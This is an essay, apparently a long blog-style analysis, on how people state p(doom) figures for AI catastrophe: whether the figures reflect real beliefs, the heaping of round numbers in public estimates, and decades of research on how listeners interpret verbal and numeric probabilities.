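*In partial defence of p(doom)*, another LessWrong post, accepts several of these criticisms but defends the number as a way to start a conversation. Its author might ask an employee of an AI company for their p(doom). If the answer is under 1%, the employee probably doesn't know the arguments and needs to hear them. If it is 80%, they can go straight to discussing what someone in that job should do. Either answer makes it natural to ask why, and the author doesn't mind whether the figure is calibrated.

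The author's own figure is around 80%. Most of the other 20% comes from the possibility that the US government will prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. The author admits to being badly calibrated on such questions, but a critic who disagrees about how likely governments are to act can still dispute the estimate. So a figure meant to start a conversation can also have reasons behind it.

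People have a motive to adjust their answers when a question is used to sort them. An employee who knows that "under 1%" will make him look ignorant may say 5%. The post concedes that exchanges of p(doom) can turn into "keynesian beauty contests". The economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers will choose. Similarly, a speaker may give the figure she expects others to find reasonable. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread complains that people ignore anyone whose p(doom) is too far from their own.

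Liron Shapira, who asks guests for their p(doom) on his show *Doom Debates*, has replied to another critic of the term. He agrees that arguing about 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if everyone thought the chance was between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range, so he estimates that an answer carries about one bit of information, as much as learning the result of a fair coin toss. That is about right, since learning whether a guest falls outside the range gives 0.92 bits if exactly a third of guests do. In one debate, the physicist Max Tegmark gave over 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball under 0.1%, and Shapira thinks this difference explains their disagreement about policy.

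Another participant in that discussion argued that "I'm worried about AI risk" is at least as vague as "50%". The number is usually more informative, because someone can be worried about a 1% risk or a 90% one. But it can also cause more misunderstanding because, as the critic replied, everyone recognises "I'm worried" as vague, whereas people take a percentage for a clear statement even when they have different events in mind.

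Another defence of these figures is that asking for one gets people to say what they think. Some researchers seem cheerful and, when asked about the risk, call it "high", as a climate scientist might. According to one reader, asking them for a p(doom) usually reveals that some expect to die, even if they first complain about the term.

Yudkowsky would prefer to ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Commenters asked whose policy he meant, and whether a policy "prevents" extinction if it leaves a 50%, 10% or 1% chance of it. Answering the second question requires a probability, but a probability alone isn't enough to choose a policy. Harford describes planners at a computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether it would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

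### Exaggerated or softened?

Tangermann writes in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He’s Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization* that AI leaders have a lot to gain by frightening investors, because the industry can then offer itself as the remedy. Lennard (2026) objects in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

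David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea that worries about AI causing extinction are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", according to openparliament.ca. He said these worries are decades old and predate OpenAI and Anthropic. This shows that the companies didn't invent the worry, but not that their executives give honest figures now. Krueger allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

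Coxon alleged the opposite, that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. Fortune (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, as saying that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, criticises people for discussing AI risk in sensational or quasi-religious language, so he evidently cares about sounding sober, but a person can care about that and still mean a figure such as 25%.

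The two accusations predict opposite gaps between what a person says in public and in private.

| Claim | Expected gap | Where it should be widest |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers exaggerate for marketing | Public figure higher than private | With investors and customers, especially before a company raises money |
| Speakers soften their wording | Public figure lower than private | In the press, especially among senior people |
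| Speakers say what they think | None beyond rounding | Nowhere in particular |

The same person could overstate her estimate to one audience and understate it to another. An executive who privately believes 15% might tell investors 25% and a newspaper 5%. Her public figures would average 15%, so anyone who compared only averages would find no gap between her public and private estimates.

Frightening people may not help a company, either. In August 2026 Amodei felt the need to deny that warnings by AI leaders were the main cause of the public's negative view of AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). Warnings might still impress investors while putting off everyone else.

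Both accusations also only make sense if the speaker has an opinion, because nobody can exaggerate or play down a belief they don't have. A company could invent a frightening percentage that none of its staff believes, but it would be fabricating a belief rather than exaggerating one.

No one has properly tested either claim. A proper test would compare the same person's public and private answers, given at about the same time, to a question with the same event, deadline and condition. Coxon's post gives no private figures to compare with the public ones. According to Gizmodo, he acknowledged that he wasn't revealing any secrets about what industry leaders believe, which would fit either a small gap between public and private figures or a gap that insiders already knew about. Marks compares senior employees with junior ones, rather than public answers with private ones. Critics who suspect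 marketing also have no private figures, and argue mainly from who benefits.

The researchers who answered Coxon did so in public, so their replies can't settle the matter. Drake Thomas of Anthropic insisted that he and his colleagues were simply scared. He said he would give up his equity for a 1% higher chance that "we make it out of this situation alive". He could be willing to do that whether he thought the risk was 5% or 50%. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probabilities for literal extinction, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes.

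Hinton comes closest to providing the pair of answers, since the personal figure he gave at METR was well above his usual public one. But he said the difference came from taking other people's opinions into account, and he no longer worked for an AI company.

An anonymous survey of laboratory staff would help detect exaggeration only if researchers could match the answers to what the same people say in public. Suppose that 80 of 100 staff put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other 20 put it at 40%. Their anonymous answers would average 12%, but if only the more worried 20 spoke to journalists, the public figures would average 40%. The difference would look like gross exaggeration even though everyone had said what they believe.

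### Signalling with a real belief

A mountain guide who wants his group to turn back may tell them there is a 40% chance of a storm. He mentions the storm to influence them, but he may also believe the figure, so we can't tell from his purpose whether he made it up.

Evidence that a speaker is using a figure as a signal counts against the speaker having a credence only to the extent that people without credences signal more often. Suppose, using invented percentages, that half of all speakers have a credence about AI catastrophe, and that 70% of them use their figure as a signal, compared with 90% of speakers who have no credence. A listener who notices that a speaker is signalling should lower the probability that the speaker has a credence from 50% to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.45), or about 44%. The listener learns little unless the two groups signal at very different rates.

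People who state a figure to show that they belong to a group may also believe it. A high p(doom) shows that someone takes the danger seriously only if other people assume he means it. Some people also keep track of their own figure when there is nobody to impress. One forecaster wrote that watching his p(doom) rise from 70% to 80% made him think harder about whether he was doing the most useful work he could, and that a fall to 60% made him more confident in his choices. He then wondered whether he had become more confident before the figure fell.

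Figures that change with the audience and not with the evidence would be a much stronger sign that a speaker is only signalling. Imagine a researcher who, in a single week, gives 30% at a safety conference, 10% to a newspaper and 2% to investors, all for the same event and deadline. She has learned nothing new and doesn't mention anyone else's opinion. She is clearly adjusting her answer, but she may still have a credence. An interviewer could find out by asking her several times in confidence. If she keeps returning to about 15%, she has a belief and adjusts the figure she states for each audience. If her confidential answers also move towards the figure she gave her most recent audience, she probably has no settled belief.

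Such a comparison has to use figures for the same event. Christiano gave 20% in Toronto and 10% on a podcast a week later, but the figures were for different events, so they don't show that he halved his estimate for a more technical audience.

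## What round numbers reveal

The percentages people give for AI catastrophe are mostly round, from Hinton's 10 to 20% to the "maybe twenty" that Levin came up with at a party. People also round numbers they know well, such as their rent or the length of their drive to work, so a round percentage may still have been worked out.

### A count of the public figures

Volunteers maintain an online list of p(doom) figures, which in late 2026 covered 39 people, from the investor Marc Andreessen at 0% to Yampolskiy at 99.9% or more. It gives ranges for 14 of them, including Hinton, and also lists Hinton's higher personal figure. The list has 54 numbers if we count each end of a range separately and treat "over 10%" as 10%.

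| Kind of number | How many | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple of 10 | 29 | 10, 20, 50, 90 |
| Other multiple of 5 | 14 | 5, 15, 25, 85 |
| Zero, including "over 0%" | 5 | Andreessen |
| Anything else | 6 | 12, 1, 0.01, 99.9 |

Zero is a multiple of every number, so it is best left out. Of the other 49 numbers, 43 (88%) are multiples of 5 and 29 (59%) are multiples of 10. Three values, 5, 10 and 50, account for 25 of the 49.

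Five of the six exceptions are at the ends of the scale: two estimates of 1%, LeCun's "under 0.01%", and Yampolskiy's 99.9% and 99.999999%. The sixth is the 12% that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave in August 2025. Between 5% and 95%, 43 of the 44 numbers are multiples of 5. If people had no preference for round numbers, we would expect about 9. The only number on the list between 25% and 70% is 50%.

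The list's editors decide who is notable enough to include and which remark to use, so it is not a sample of AI researchers or of everyone with an opinion. It has Christiano at 50%, which is close to what he said on a podcast, rather than the 46% in his own table. It has Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the funder Open Philanthropy, at 10 to 90%. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone below 10% or above 90%, which is more a view about other people's confidence than a range of his own. Altman and Hassabis are both listed at "over 0%". The numbers also aren't independent, since Musk's 10 to 20% probably came from Hinton. Different editors might have produced a somewhat different count, but it is very unlikely that it would have been close to 9 out of 44.

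### Why people answer in fives and tens

Survey researchers call this clustering heaping, and they find it whenever they ask people for a percent chance. Some of it is specific to the number 50. In several surveys, surprisingly many people answered 50 when asked about unlikely events such as dying from breast cancer. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies of this "blip" and found that it disappeared when people could choose from a scale marked with the possible answers. They concluded that some people who have to produce a number unaided say 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, treated the excess 50s as uses of that phrase rather than as numerical estimates, and looked for a way to redistribute them over the scale.

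Interview guests who are asked for their p(doom) also have to come up with a number unaided, so some of the seven 50s on the list may mean "no idea". Christiano's "50/50" doesn't, because he got it by adding up separate estimates.

Heaping on other values is harder to interpret, because someone who answers "30" might mean exactly 30 or anything from 25 to 35. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, proposed using all of a person's answers to infer how much she rounds. If she answers dozens of questions using only multiples of 10, her "30" can reasonably be read as "between 25 and 35". They applied this method to the 2006 round of the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey of people over 50.

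*Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) extended the work to seven rounds of the survey between 2002 and 2014, with an average of 107 answers per person. One question asked for the chance of an economic depression in the United States within ten years. Like p(doom), it concerns a large, loosely defined disaster with a time limit. Of about 47,000 people who gave a number, nearly 99% chose a multiple of 5, and a quarter chose 50. By that standard, the people on the p(doom) list do not use round numbers unusually often.

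About half of the respondents gave more precise answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, while only about 5% did the opposite. The p(doom) list has the same pattern, with 1s and a 99.9 at the ends and only 50 in the middle. This makes sense if people care about ratios, since moving from 1% to 2% doubles a risk, while moving from 50% to 51% barely changes it.

People also seem to round out of habit, whatever the topic. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted respondents by the most precise answers they gave, and about 80% were in the same or a neighbouring category two years later. People with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests rounded less. A researcher who says "10%" about AI may therefore be rounding as they would on any other topic.

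In 2016 the survey's interviewers asked 1,255 people for the percent chance that they would develop dementia, then asked them directly whether their answer was exact or was rounded or approximate. Anyone who said it was rounded or approximate could then give a more exact number or a range.

About 35% of respondents said their first answer was exact, and another 14% replaced it with a different single number. But 47% had an imprecise belief and gave a range, typically 20 percentage points wide, though most of them had first given a single number. So people often state a single number when they have a range in mind, because the question asked for a single number.

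About three in ten of the people who gave a range chose one that excluded their own first answer. Someone might say 50%, then a moment later put the chance at 20 to 40%. The follow-up may have made them think harder and change their minds, or the first number may have had little to do with what they believed. Either way, a quick first answer can be a poor guide to a belief the same person can describe half a minute later.

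The dementia answers are also evidence against reading every 50 as "I don't know." People who first said 50 were no more likely than respondents overall to end up giving a range, and their ranges were just as narrow.

### What one "10%" can stand for

Suppose five podcast guests have considered the same event with the same deadline, and the probabilities they assign to it range from 6% to 14%. The percentages they state depend on how coarsely they round.

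| Belief | To the nearest 1 | To the nearest 5 | To the nearest 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 5% | 10% |
| 8% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 12% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| 14% | 14% | 15% | 10% |

If a guest says "10%" and rounds to the nearest percentage point, her actual estimate is between 9.5% and 10.5%. If she rounds to the nearest 5 points, it is between 7.5% and 12.5%, and if she rounds to the nearest 10, it is between 5% and 15%. The top of the last range is three times the bottom, a difference that would matter a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

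The listener can make an educated guess about which kind of guest she is. Suppose her belief could equally well be any whole percentage from 5 to 14. If she rounds to the nearest 1, she will say "10%" for only one of those ten values. If she rounds to the nearest 5, she will say it for five of them, and if she rounds to the nearest 10, for all ten. A listener who started out thinking the three habits equally common should now give them probabilities of about 6%, 31% and 63%. That favours coarse rounding but does not establish it, and the listener would need more of her answers to be surer.

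Public speakers rarely give enough estimates to show how they round. Hinton's figures are nearly all multiples of 10, apart from extremes such as the 1% he calls silly. If we treat them like survey answers rounded to the nearest 10, his "10 to 20%" could mean anything from 5% to 25%. Buterin's 12% shows that he sometimes uses a finer scale, but one answer isn't enough to show how finely he distinguishes between probabilities.

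Christiano has given many such answers, and they show a weakness in the method. His table for 2023 contains 7%, 9%, 11% and 22%, so Giustinelli and colleagues' procedure would classify him as rounding low values to the nearest percentage point and would treat his 22% as 21.5 to 22.5%. But he meant the numbers only as rough values, and several weren't round only because they had to add up. Rounding is also just one source of vagueness, so a person can give an unrounded number for a very unsettled belief.

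Rounded figures can also distort disagreements. Giustinelli and colleagues imagine two people who round to the nearest 25. If one believes 37% and the other 38%, they will say "25%" and "50%" and seem far apart. If they believe 40% and 60%, both will say "50%" and seem to agree. Rounding probably explains some of the gaps between p(doom) figures, though it can't explain a gap between 10% and 90%.

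### How listeners hear round numbers

When someone says she waited forty minutes, nobody objects if it was thirty-eight, but "forty-one minutes" suggests that she checked a clock. In "Approximate interpretations of number words" (2009), the linguist Manfred Krifka explained this difference partly by the kind of reasoning in the calculation above. A listener who hears a short, round number assumes that the speaker is using a coarse scale, because an exact value would probably not be round. Speakers can rely on this assumption, so "10%" normally means "about 10%", and a speaker who leaves out "roughly" isn't necessarily claiming precision.

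Justine Kao and colleagues also studied exaggeration in "Nonliteral understanding of number words" (2014). They asked people to interpret remarks about the prices of everyday items such as electric kettles. If a speaker says a kettle cost $50, listeners allow a few dollars either way, and if he says $51, they are more inclined to take the figure as exact. If he says $10,000, they conclude that it cost far less and that he is upset about the price. Kao and colleagues could predict these judgements with a model in which the listener considers both which prices are plausible for a kettle and whether the speaker wants to convey the price or how he feels about it.

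People know roughly what kettles cost, but they don't agree on the risk from AI. A listener who thinks the chance is one in a million will probably hear "10%" as an exaggeration that expresses alarm, like saying a kettle cost $10,000, while one who thinks it is 15% will hear an ordinary estimate. So whether a p(doom) sounds like a belief or a signal may depend as much on the listener's own opinion as on anything the speaker did.

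Economists have measured uncertainty by counting how many people in a survey give rounded answers, on the assumption that people round when they are unsure. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, tested that assumption. In July 2024 Germany's central bank asked households how likely various rates of inflation were, and 92% used only multiples of 5. Of the 2,174 who gave their main reason for rounding, 41% said the round numbers were what they expected, 24% that they wanted to simplify, and only 14% that they were uncertain. Those who said they were uncertain turned out to be about as uncertain about inflation as everyone else. Each household's percentages had to add up to 100, which is easier with fives and tens, so households may have rounded more than they otherwise would.

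Households that rounded more were more uncertain on average. *Uncertainty Measures from Partially Rounded Probabilistic Forecast Surveys* (Glas and Hartmann, 2022) found that professional forecasters who rounded more were less uncertain. Glas and Hartmann's explanation, as reported by Dovern and Glas, is that professionals who round rely more on judgement, which makes them overconfident. If AI researchers are like these professionals, a round p(doom) could come from someone who is too sure of it. Nobody yet knows whether uncertainty causes rounding. Dovern (2026) registered a trial in January to test this by giving people information that changes how uncertain they are.

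People also round more when they speak. *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* reports fewer answers ending in 0 or 5 when people replied by text message than when they replied aloud, whether the interviewer was a person or a machine. In *Video in Survey Interviews*, people in live video interviews were more likely to round at least once than people who filled in a web survey. The questions in both experiments were about everyday quantities, such as how many films a person had seen, not probabilities. But many p(doom) figures come from podcasts and stage interviews, so we should expect them to be rounder than the same people's written estimates.

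### Small probabilities

People have many round percentages to choose from between 1% and 100%, but very few below 1%. They say "half a percent" and perhaps "a tenth of a percent", then switch to "one in a thousand" or stop using numbers. Yet probabilities below 1% can differ by much larger factors than those above it. One in a million is 10,000 times smaller than 1%, while 1% is only 100 times smaller than certainty.

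Only two of the 54 numbers on the list lie between 0 and 1%, and one is LeCun's "under 0.01%". Next to it, the editors quote his remark that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. The entry for Grady Booch, a software engineer, is "about 0%", and the accompanying note compares the risk to all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner and suffocating him. Booch evidently thinks the chance is absurdly small, and the comparison conveys that better than any familiar percentage.

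Someone who does name a percentage may overstate a small risk. Suppose 100 people all put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, and an interviewer asks each for a whole number. If 70 say 0 and 30 say 1, their average is 0.3%, three times what any of them believes. Taken literally, the 70 answers of 0 also mean that catastrophe is impossible. The dementia questions gave some evidence that people overstate small risks this way. Among people who said they had rounded and then gave a single more exact number, those whose exact number was very small tended to have given a higher one at first.

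A stated "1%" is therefore especially hard to interpret. It could be a real estimate of one in a hundred, or just the smallest number that came to mind. An interviewer could find out by asking whether one in a thousand would be too low.

### What extra digits add

Some extra precision is valuable. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics and replaced each one with a standard value for a broader category, such as "likely" or "unlikely". They tested several sets of categories, including ones recommended to intelligence analysts. Friedman and colleagues found that this consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and that the loss did not depend on extreme forecasts, short deadlines or one particular way of scoring.

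Rounding hurt some forecasters more than others. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock, one of Friedman's co-authors, describe a similar test on the tournament's best performers, known as superforecasters. The superforecasters lost accuracy even when the researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5 percentage points, while ordinary participants lost little even with rounding to the nearest 20.

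Rounding a probability can reduce accuracy much less than replacing it with a word. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)², and lower is better. If the true chance is 7% and a forecaster says 7%, her average score is 0.0651. Rounding to 10% adds 0.03², or 0.0009, which makes the score about 1.4% worse. If she instead says "unlikely" and a listener takes that as 25%, the listener's forecast adds 0.18², or 0.0324, which makes the score about 50% worse.

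So a speaker who says "10%" conveys most of the information they have, and much more would be lost by giving no number at all. Participants in the tournament also found out whether they were right and could learn from it. Nobody has had that practice with AI catastrophe, so there is little reason to think anyone can usefully distinguish 12% from 10%.

Arithmetic can add digits to an estimate without adding knowledge. In June 2025, a forum contributor published a p(doom) of 2.76% by 2040 and showed every step of his calculation. He had just debated Shapira of *Doom Debates*, and he began with Shapira's list of eleven claims that would each undermine the case for doom. He gave most of them a probability, such as 15% that human-level AI won't arrive by 2040 and 50% that the most powerful AI won't try to take over the universe. This first step gave 30.63%.

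He then multiplied 30.63% by three more numbers: 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because most superforecasters thought the risk was tiny, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed to expect things to go well. The result was 2.76%.

The three multipliers are all round guesses. If the first could reasonably be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, the second from 0.1 to 0.4 and the third from 0.4 to 0.8, the answer could be anything from 0.7% to 8.8%. One commenter suspected that he would have chosen different multipliers if the first stage had come out differently.

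He also multiplies the probability by what he calls Bayes factors, when he should multiply the odds. A Bayes factor expresses how much more probable some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 30.63% corresponds to odds of 0.4415, and multiplying those odds by 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6 gives 0.0397, or a probability of about 3.8%. The resulting error is larger than the precision implied by two decimal places.

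Yet the post is good evidence that its writer has a belief. He defined his terms, gave reasons and said which of them were "nothing but vibes". He also wrote that before starting he had thought the risk was between 1% and 5%. Both 2.76% and the corrected 3.8% fall inside that range, so those round numbers described his opinion at least as well as the exact figure he ended with.

Reports put Yampolskiy's estimate at 99.9% and 99.99%, and he gave 99.999999% in a March 2024 post. Taken literally, these figures leave humanity one chance in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. He probably doesn't distinguish between these odds, and the extra nines are better understood as emphasis from a man who is very sure of his conclusion.

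### Round numbers and the five readings

A round number helps a listener judge what a speaker meant by a percentage only if some kinds of speaker round much more than others. As an invented example, suppose 85% of speakers who have a considered probability would state a multiple of 5, as would 95% of those who make up a number on the spot. If a listener initially thinks the two kinds of speaker are equally likely, hearing "10%" should raise the probability that the speaker made up the number from 50% to only about 53%.

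A listener would learn more from hearing "12%". On the same assumptions, it would raise the chance that the number is a considered probability from 50% to 75%, since people who make up a number rarely pick one that isn't round. But even an unround number may establish little. The one in the forum post certainly came from a calculation, but that calculation was based on guesses.

Heaping fits particularly well with people having only a rough credence. When interviewers let people give a range for their chance of dementia, nearly half did, although most of them had first given a single number. The finer values at the ends of the p(doom) list, such as 1% and 0.01%, also suggest that some speakers choose numbers with a little care, because someone picking any convenient figure wouldn't need them. But the respondents whose ranges excluded their first answers seem more like people who had made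 up a number and then thought about it. People probably do both when they talk about AI, and a list of round figures can't show how often they do each.

Round numbers also make it hard to tell when one person has borrowed another's figure. Musk's 10 to 20% could easily pass for an independent estimate. Leike and Karnofsky both appear at 10 to 90%, which could easily be a coincidence because there are so few round ranges to choose from. If two people had both said 13 to 22%, copying would be the obvious explanation. Readers also can't tell from the number alone whether a speaker has moved from 15% to 10% to suit an audience, since both figures are round.

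Speakers who mainly want to warn people and speakers who want to communicate a sincere estimate have the same practical reasons to prefer round figures. Listeners repeat them easily, and *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* reports that people found health risks more believable, and remembered them better, when the risks were given as whole numbers rather than with decimals.

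Interviewers could learn more by borrowing the surveys' follow-up questions. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether each answer was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. A host who hears "10%" could ask the same thing, then ask whether the number is exact, and then ask for a range. A guest who replies "5 to 20%" probably has a rough credence, but a reply of "30 to 40%" would contradict the 10% that would otherwise have been reported.

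## Experiments on probability words and what they imply for spoken numbers

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told policymakers that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a historian in the CIA office that produced the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planning head, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

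The board members had worked on the text together and thought they agreed. If each already had odds in mind, the phrase "serious possibility" had hidden their disagreement. But some may have had no odds in mind until Kent asked, since a committee can approve such a phrase without anyone settling on a number.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that gave five phrases fixed meanings. "Probable" stood for 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" for 7%, give or take about 5. Some officers pasted the chart on their walls, and others laughed at it. One of the colleagues Kent called "poets" complained that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. No phrase on the chart covers the odds between 12% and 20%, where most of Hinton's usual range lies.

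### How widely the meanings vary

Psychologists later measured the kind of disagreement Kent had come across. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) showed people pairs of spinners, discs on which the size of a sector represents a probability. The participants judged which spinner better fitted a word such as "doubtful" or "likely", and by how much. The researchers used these judgements to work out how well each probability fitted the word for each person. The results also predicted how well the same people would judge two different words to fit a single spinner, so the participants had not been answering at random.

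People differed widely in what they meant by a word, and each person's words also covered a range. When the researchers asked for the lowest and highest probability each word could stand for, the limits were typically about 10 percentage points apart for "almost certain" and more than 50 points apart for "possible", according to *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995). A wide range within one person may do no harm, because a vague word suits an imprecise belief, but differences between people cause misunderstandings, because a listener applies her own range to the speaker's word.

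Putting a probability phrase in a full sentence does not necessarily help people agree on what it means. In 1982 Ruth Beyth-Marom had political forecasters translate probability phrases into numbers, and they disagreed more when a phrase appeared in a specific context than when it stood alone. Wallsten and Budescu suggest that people interpret the context differently as well as the phrase. People also tend to underestimate how much they disagree. In 1988 Wibecke Brun and Karl Halvor Teigen asked doctors for ranges that would contain 90% of other doctors' interpretations, and on average the ranges contained less than 65%.

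Newer research has found similar variation. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (2021) reviewed 24 studies covering 145 terms. "Rare" meant 10% on average and "very likely" 84%, but answers varied widely within and between studies. In *Words of estimative probability*, Collins discusses a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, in which answers for "a real possibility" spanned roughly the same 20% to 80% range that Kent had heard.

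Organisations have tried to solve the problem by defining their terms, as Kent did. The US National Weather Service lets its forecasters say "chance" of rain only for probabilities of 30, 40 or 50%. Wallsten and colleagues asked weather forecasters what the word meant in a medical setting. On average, they took a "chance" that a twisted ankle was sprained as 39%, and a "chance" that a flu shot would have life-threatening effects as 18%. Sprains are common and life-threatening reactions to flu shots are rare, so the forecasters' prior beliefs about each event evidently affected how they interpreted the word.

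The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also defines its probability terms. For example, "likely" means at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. David Budescu and colleagues gave people in 24 countries eight sentences from an IPCC report and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the scientists had meant. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* reports that readers gave values closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than it should.

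According to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, giving readers the IPCC's conversion table made only a slight difference. Printing the numbers beside the words works better. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 924 people and the official scale of the US intelligence agencies. When the text gave the range in brackets straight after the phrase, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time on average, against 32% with no range. Ranges that readers had to click on or hover over made no substantial difference. Even with the numbers in the sentence, many readers attached their own meaning to the phrase.

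### Severe outcomes and tactful speakers

In 1990 Elke Weber and Denis Hilton reported that people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it referred to a more serious medical condition. They suggested that severe events draw attention to higher probabilities, which they called a "worry effect". The effect was hard to isolate because serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, and people attach lower numbers to a phrase when the event is rare. A 1991 study of cancer patients found no such difference between phrases describing the risk of death and the risk of illness from a blood transfusion.

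In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert compared two conditions that were about equally common in France, deafness and insomnia. They asked 810 adults to imagine their family doctor had said they would "possibly" develop each condition soon. The participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They also said whether the doctor had chosen the word because he was unsure or because he wanted to break the news tactfully.

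| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |
| Best-fitting probability, all participants | 59% | 67% |
| Best-fitting probability, those who thought he was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| Best-fitting probability, those who thought he was being tactful | 71% | 74% |

People attached a higher probability to "possibly deaf" than to "possibly suffering from insomnia", but the difference almost disappeared among people who interpreted the doctor's motive the same way. Severity seems to raise the number mainly by making listeners suspect that the doctor is being tactful. But the participants chose their own interpretation of the motive, so the experiment does not prove that suspecting tact caused the higher numbers. People who already expected the worst might have been more likely to think the doctor was being kind.

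An AI researcher who calls human extinction "possible" could get the same reaction. Listeners who think the researcher is breaking bad news gently would infer a high probability, and Coxon's allegation that executives choose careful words for the press encourages that interpretation. But human extinction has never happened, and listeners who treat it as a very rare event would infer a low probability. The experiments don't show which tendency is stronger for extinction.

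### Words that point in opposite directions

Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, recalls an experiment with two imaginary forecasters, one who said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and one who said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of the people who compared the statements thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right. Two thirds chose the first, even though that forecaster seemed to have thought the event less probable.

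Probability words have a property Teigen calls directionality. "Possible" and "a chance" draw attention to the event happening, while "not certain" and "doubtful" draw attention to it not happening. Teigen and Brun tested phrases by asking people to finish sentences such as "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because ...". People gave reasons for a rise after "possible" and reasons against one after "not quite certain". They disagreed about how probable a phrase made an event, but hardly ever about the phrase's direction.

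The direction of a probability phrase can change what people recommend. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes a study in which participants advised a migraine patient about a new treatment. Nearly everyone recommended it when it was described as having "some possibility" of helping, but only a third did when told it was "quite uncertain" that it would help. People took both phrases to mean about 30 to 35%. Of those who received only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

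Official vocabularies also differ in whether they make the same probability sound high or low. The table shows what some of them call a 10% chance, including a scale that Kenneth Calman, then England's chief medical officer, recommended for medical risks.

| Vocabulary | Term for a 10% chance |
|---|---|
| Kent's chart | "almost certainly not" |
| NATO intelligence reports | "unlikely" |
| IPCC climate reports | "very unlikely" or "unlikely" |
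| US rain forecasts | "slight chance" |
| Calman's scale of medical risks | "high risk" |

By Kent's definitions, a newspaper could accurately report a 10% chance of extinction as "AI will almost certainly not kill everyone". Few readers would recognise that as a warning. Kent himself noted in 1964 that a 30% chance of something important deserves attention, but that an analyst who calls it "improbable" will sound more dismissive than she intends.

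More recent experiments support his concern. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with a total of 4,150 people. Participants thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when the text called it "unlikely" than when the text gave it "a small probability".

Percentages have a less definite direction than words. When people were asked to explain why a team had a 30% chance of success, they gave reasons for success about half the time. When the outcome was undesirable, most people gave reasons why it would happen, even at lower percentages. If that holds for AI, "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" will make listeners think about how it could happen, even though it also means a 90% chance that it won't.

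### Giving words and receiving numbers

People tend to want numbers from others but prefer to give their own estimates in words. Ido Erev and Brent Cohen (1990) found this among sports journalists who forecast basketball results and students who had to use the forecasts. In 1993 Wallsten and colleagues surveyed 442 students, of whom 65% preferred to express uncertainty in words and 70% preferred to receive it as numbers. About a third had both preferences, and almost nobody preferred to give numbers and receive words.

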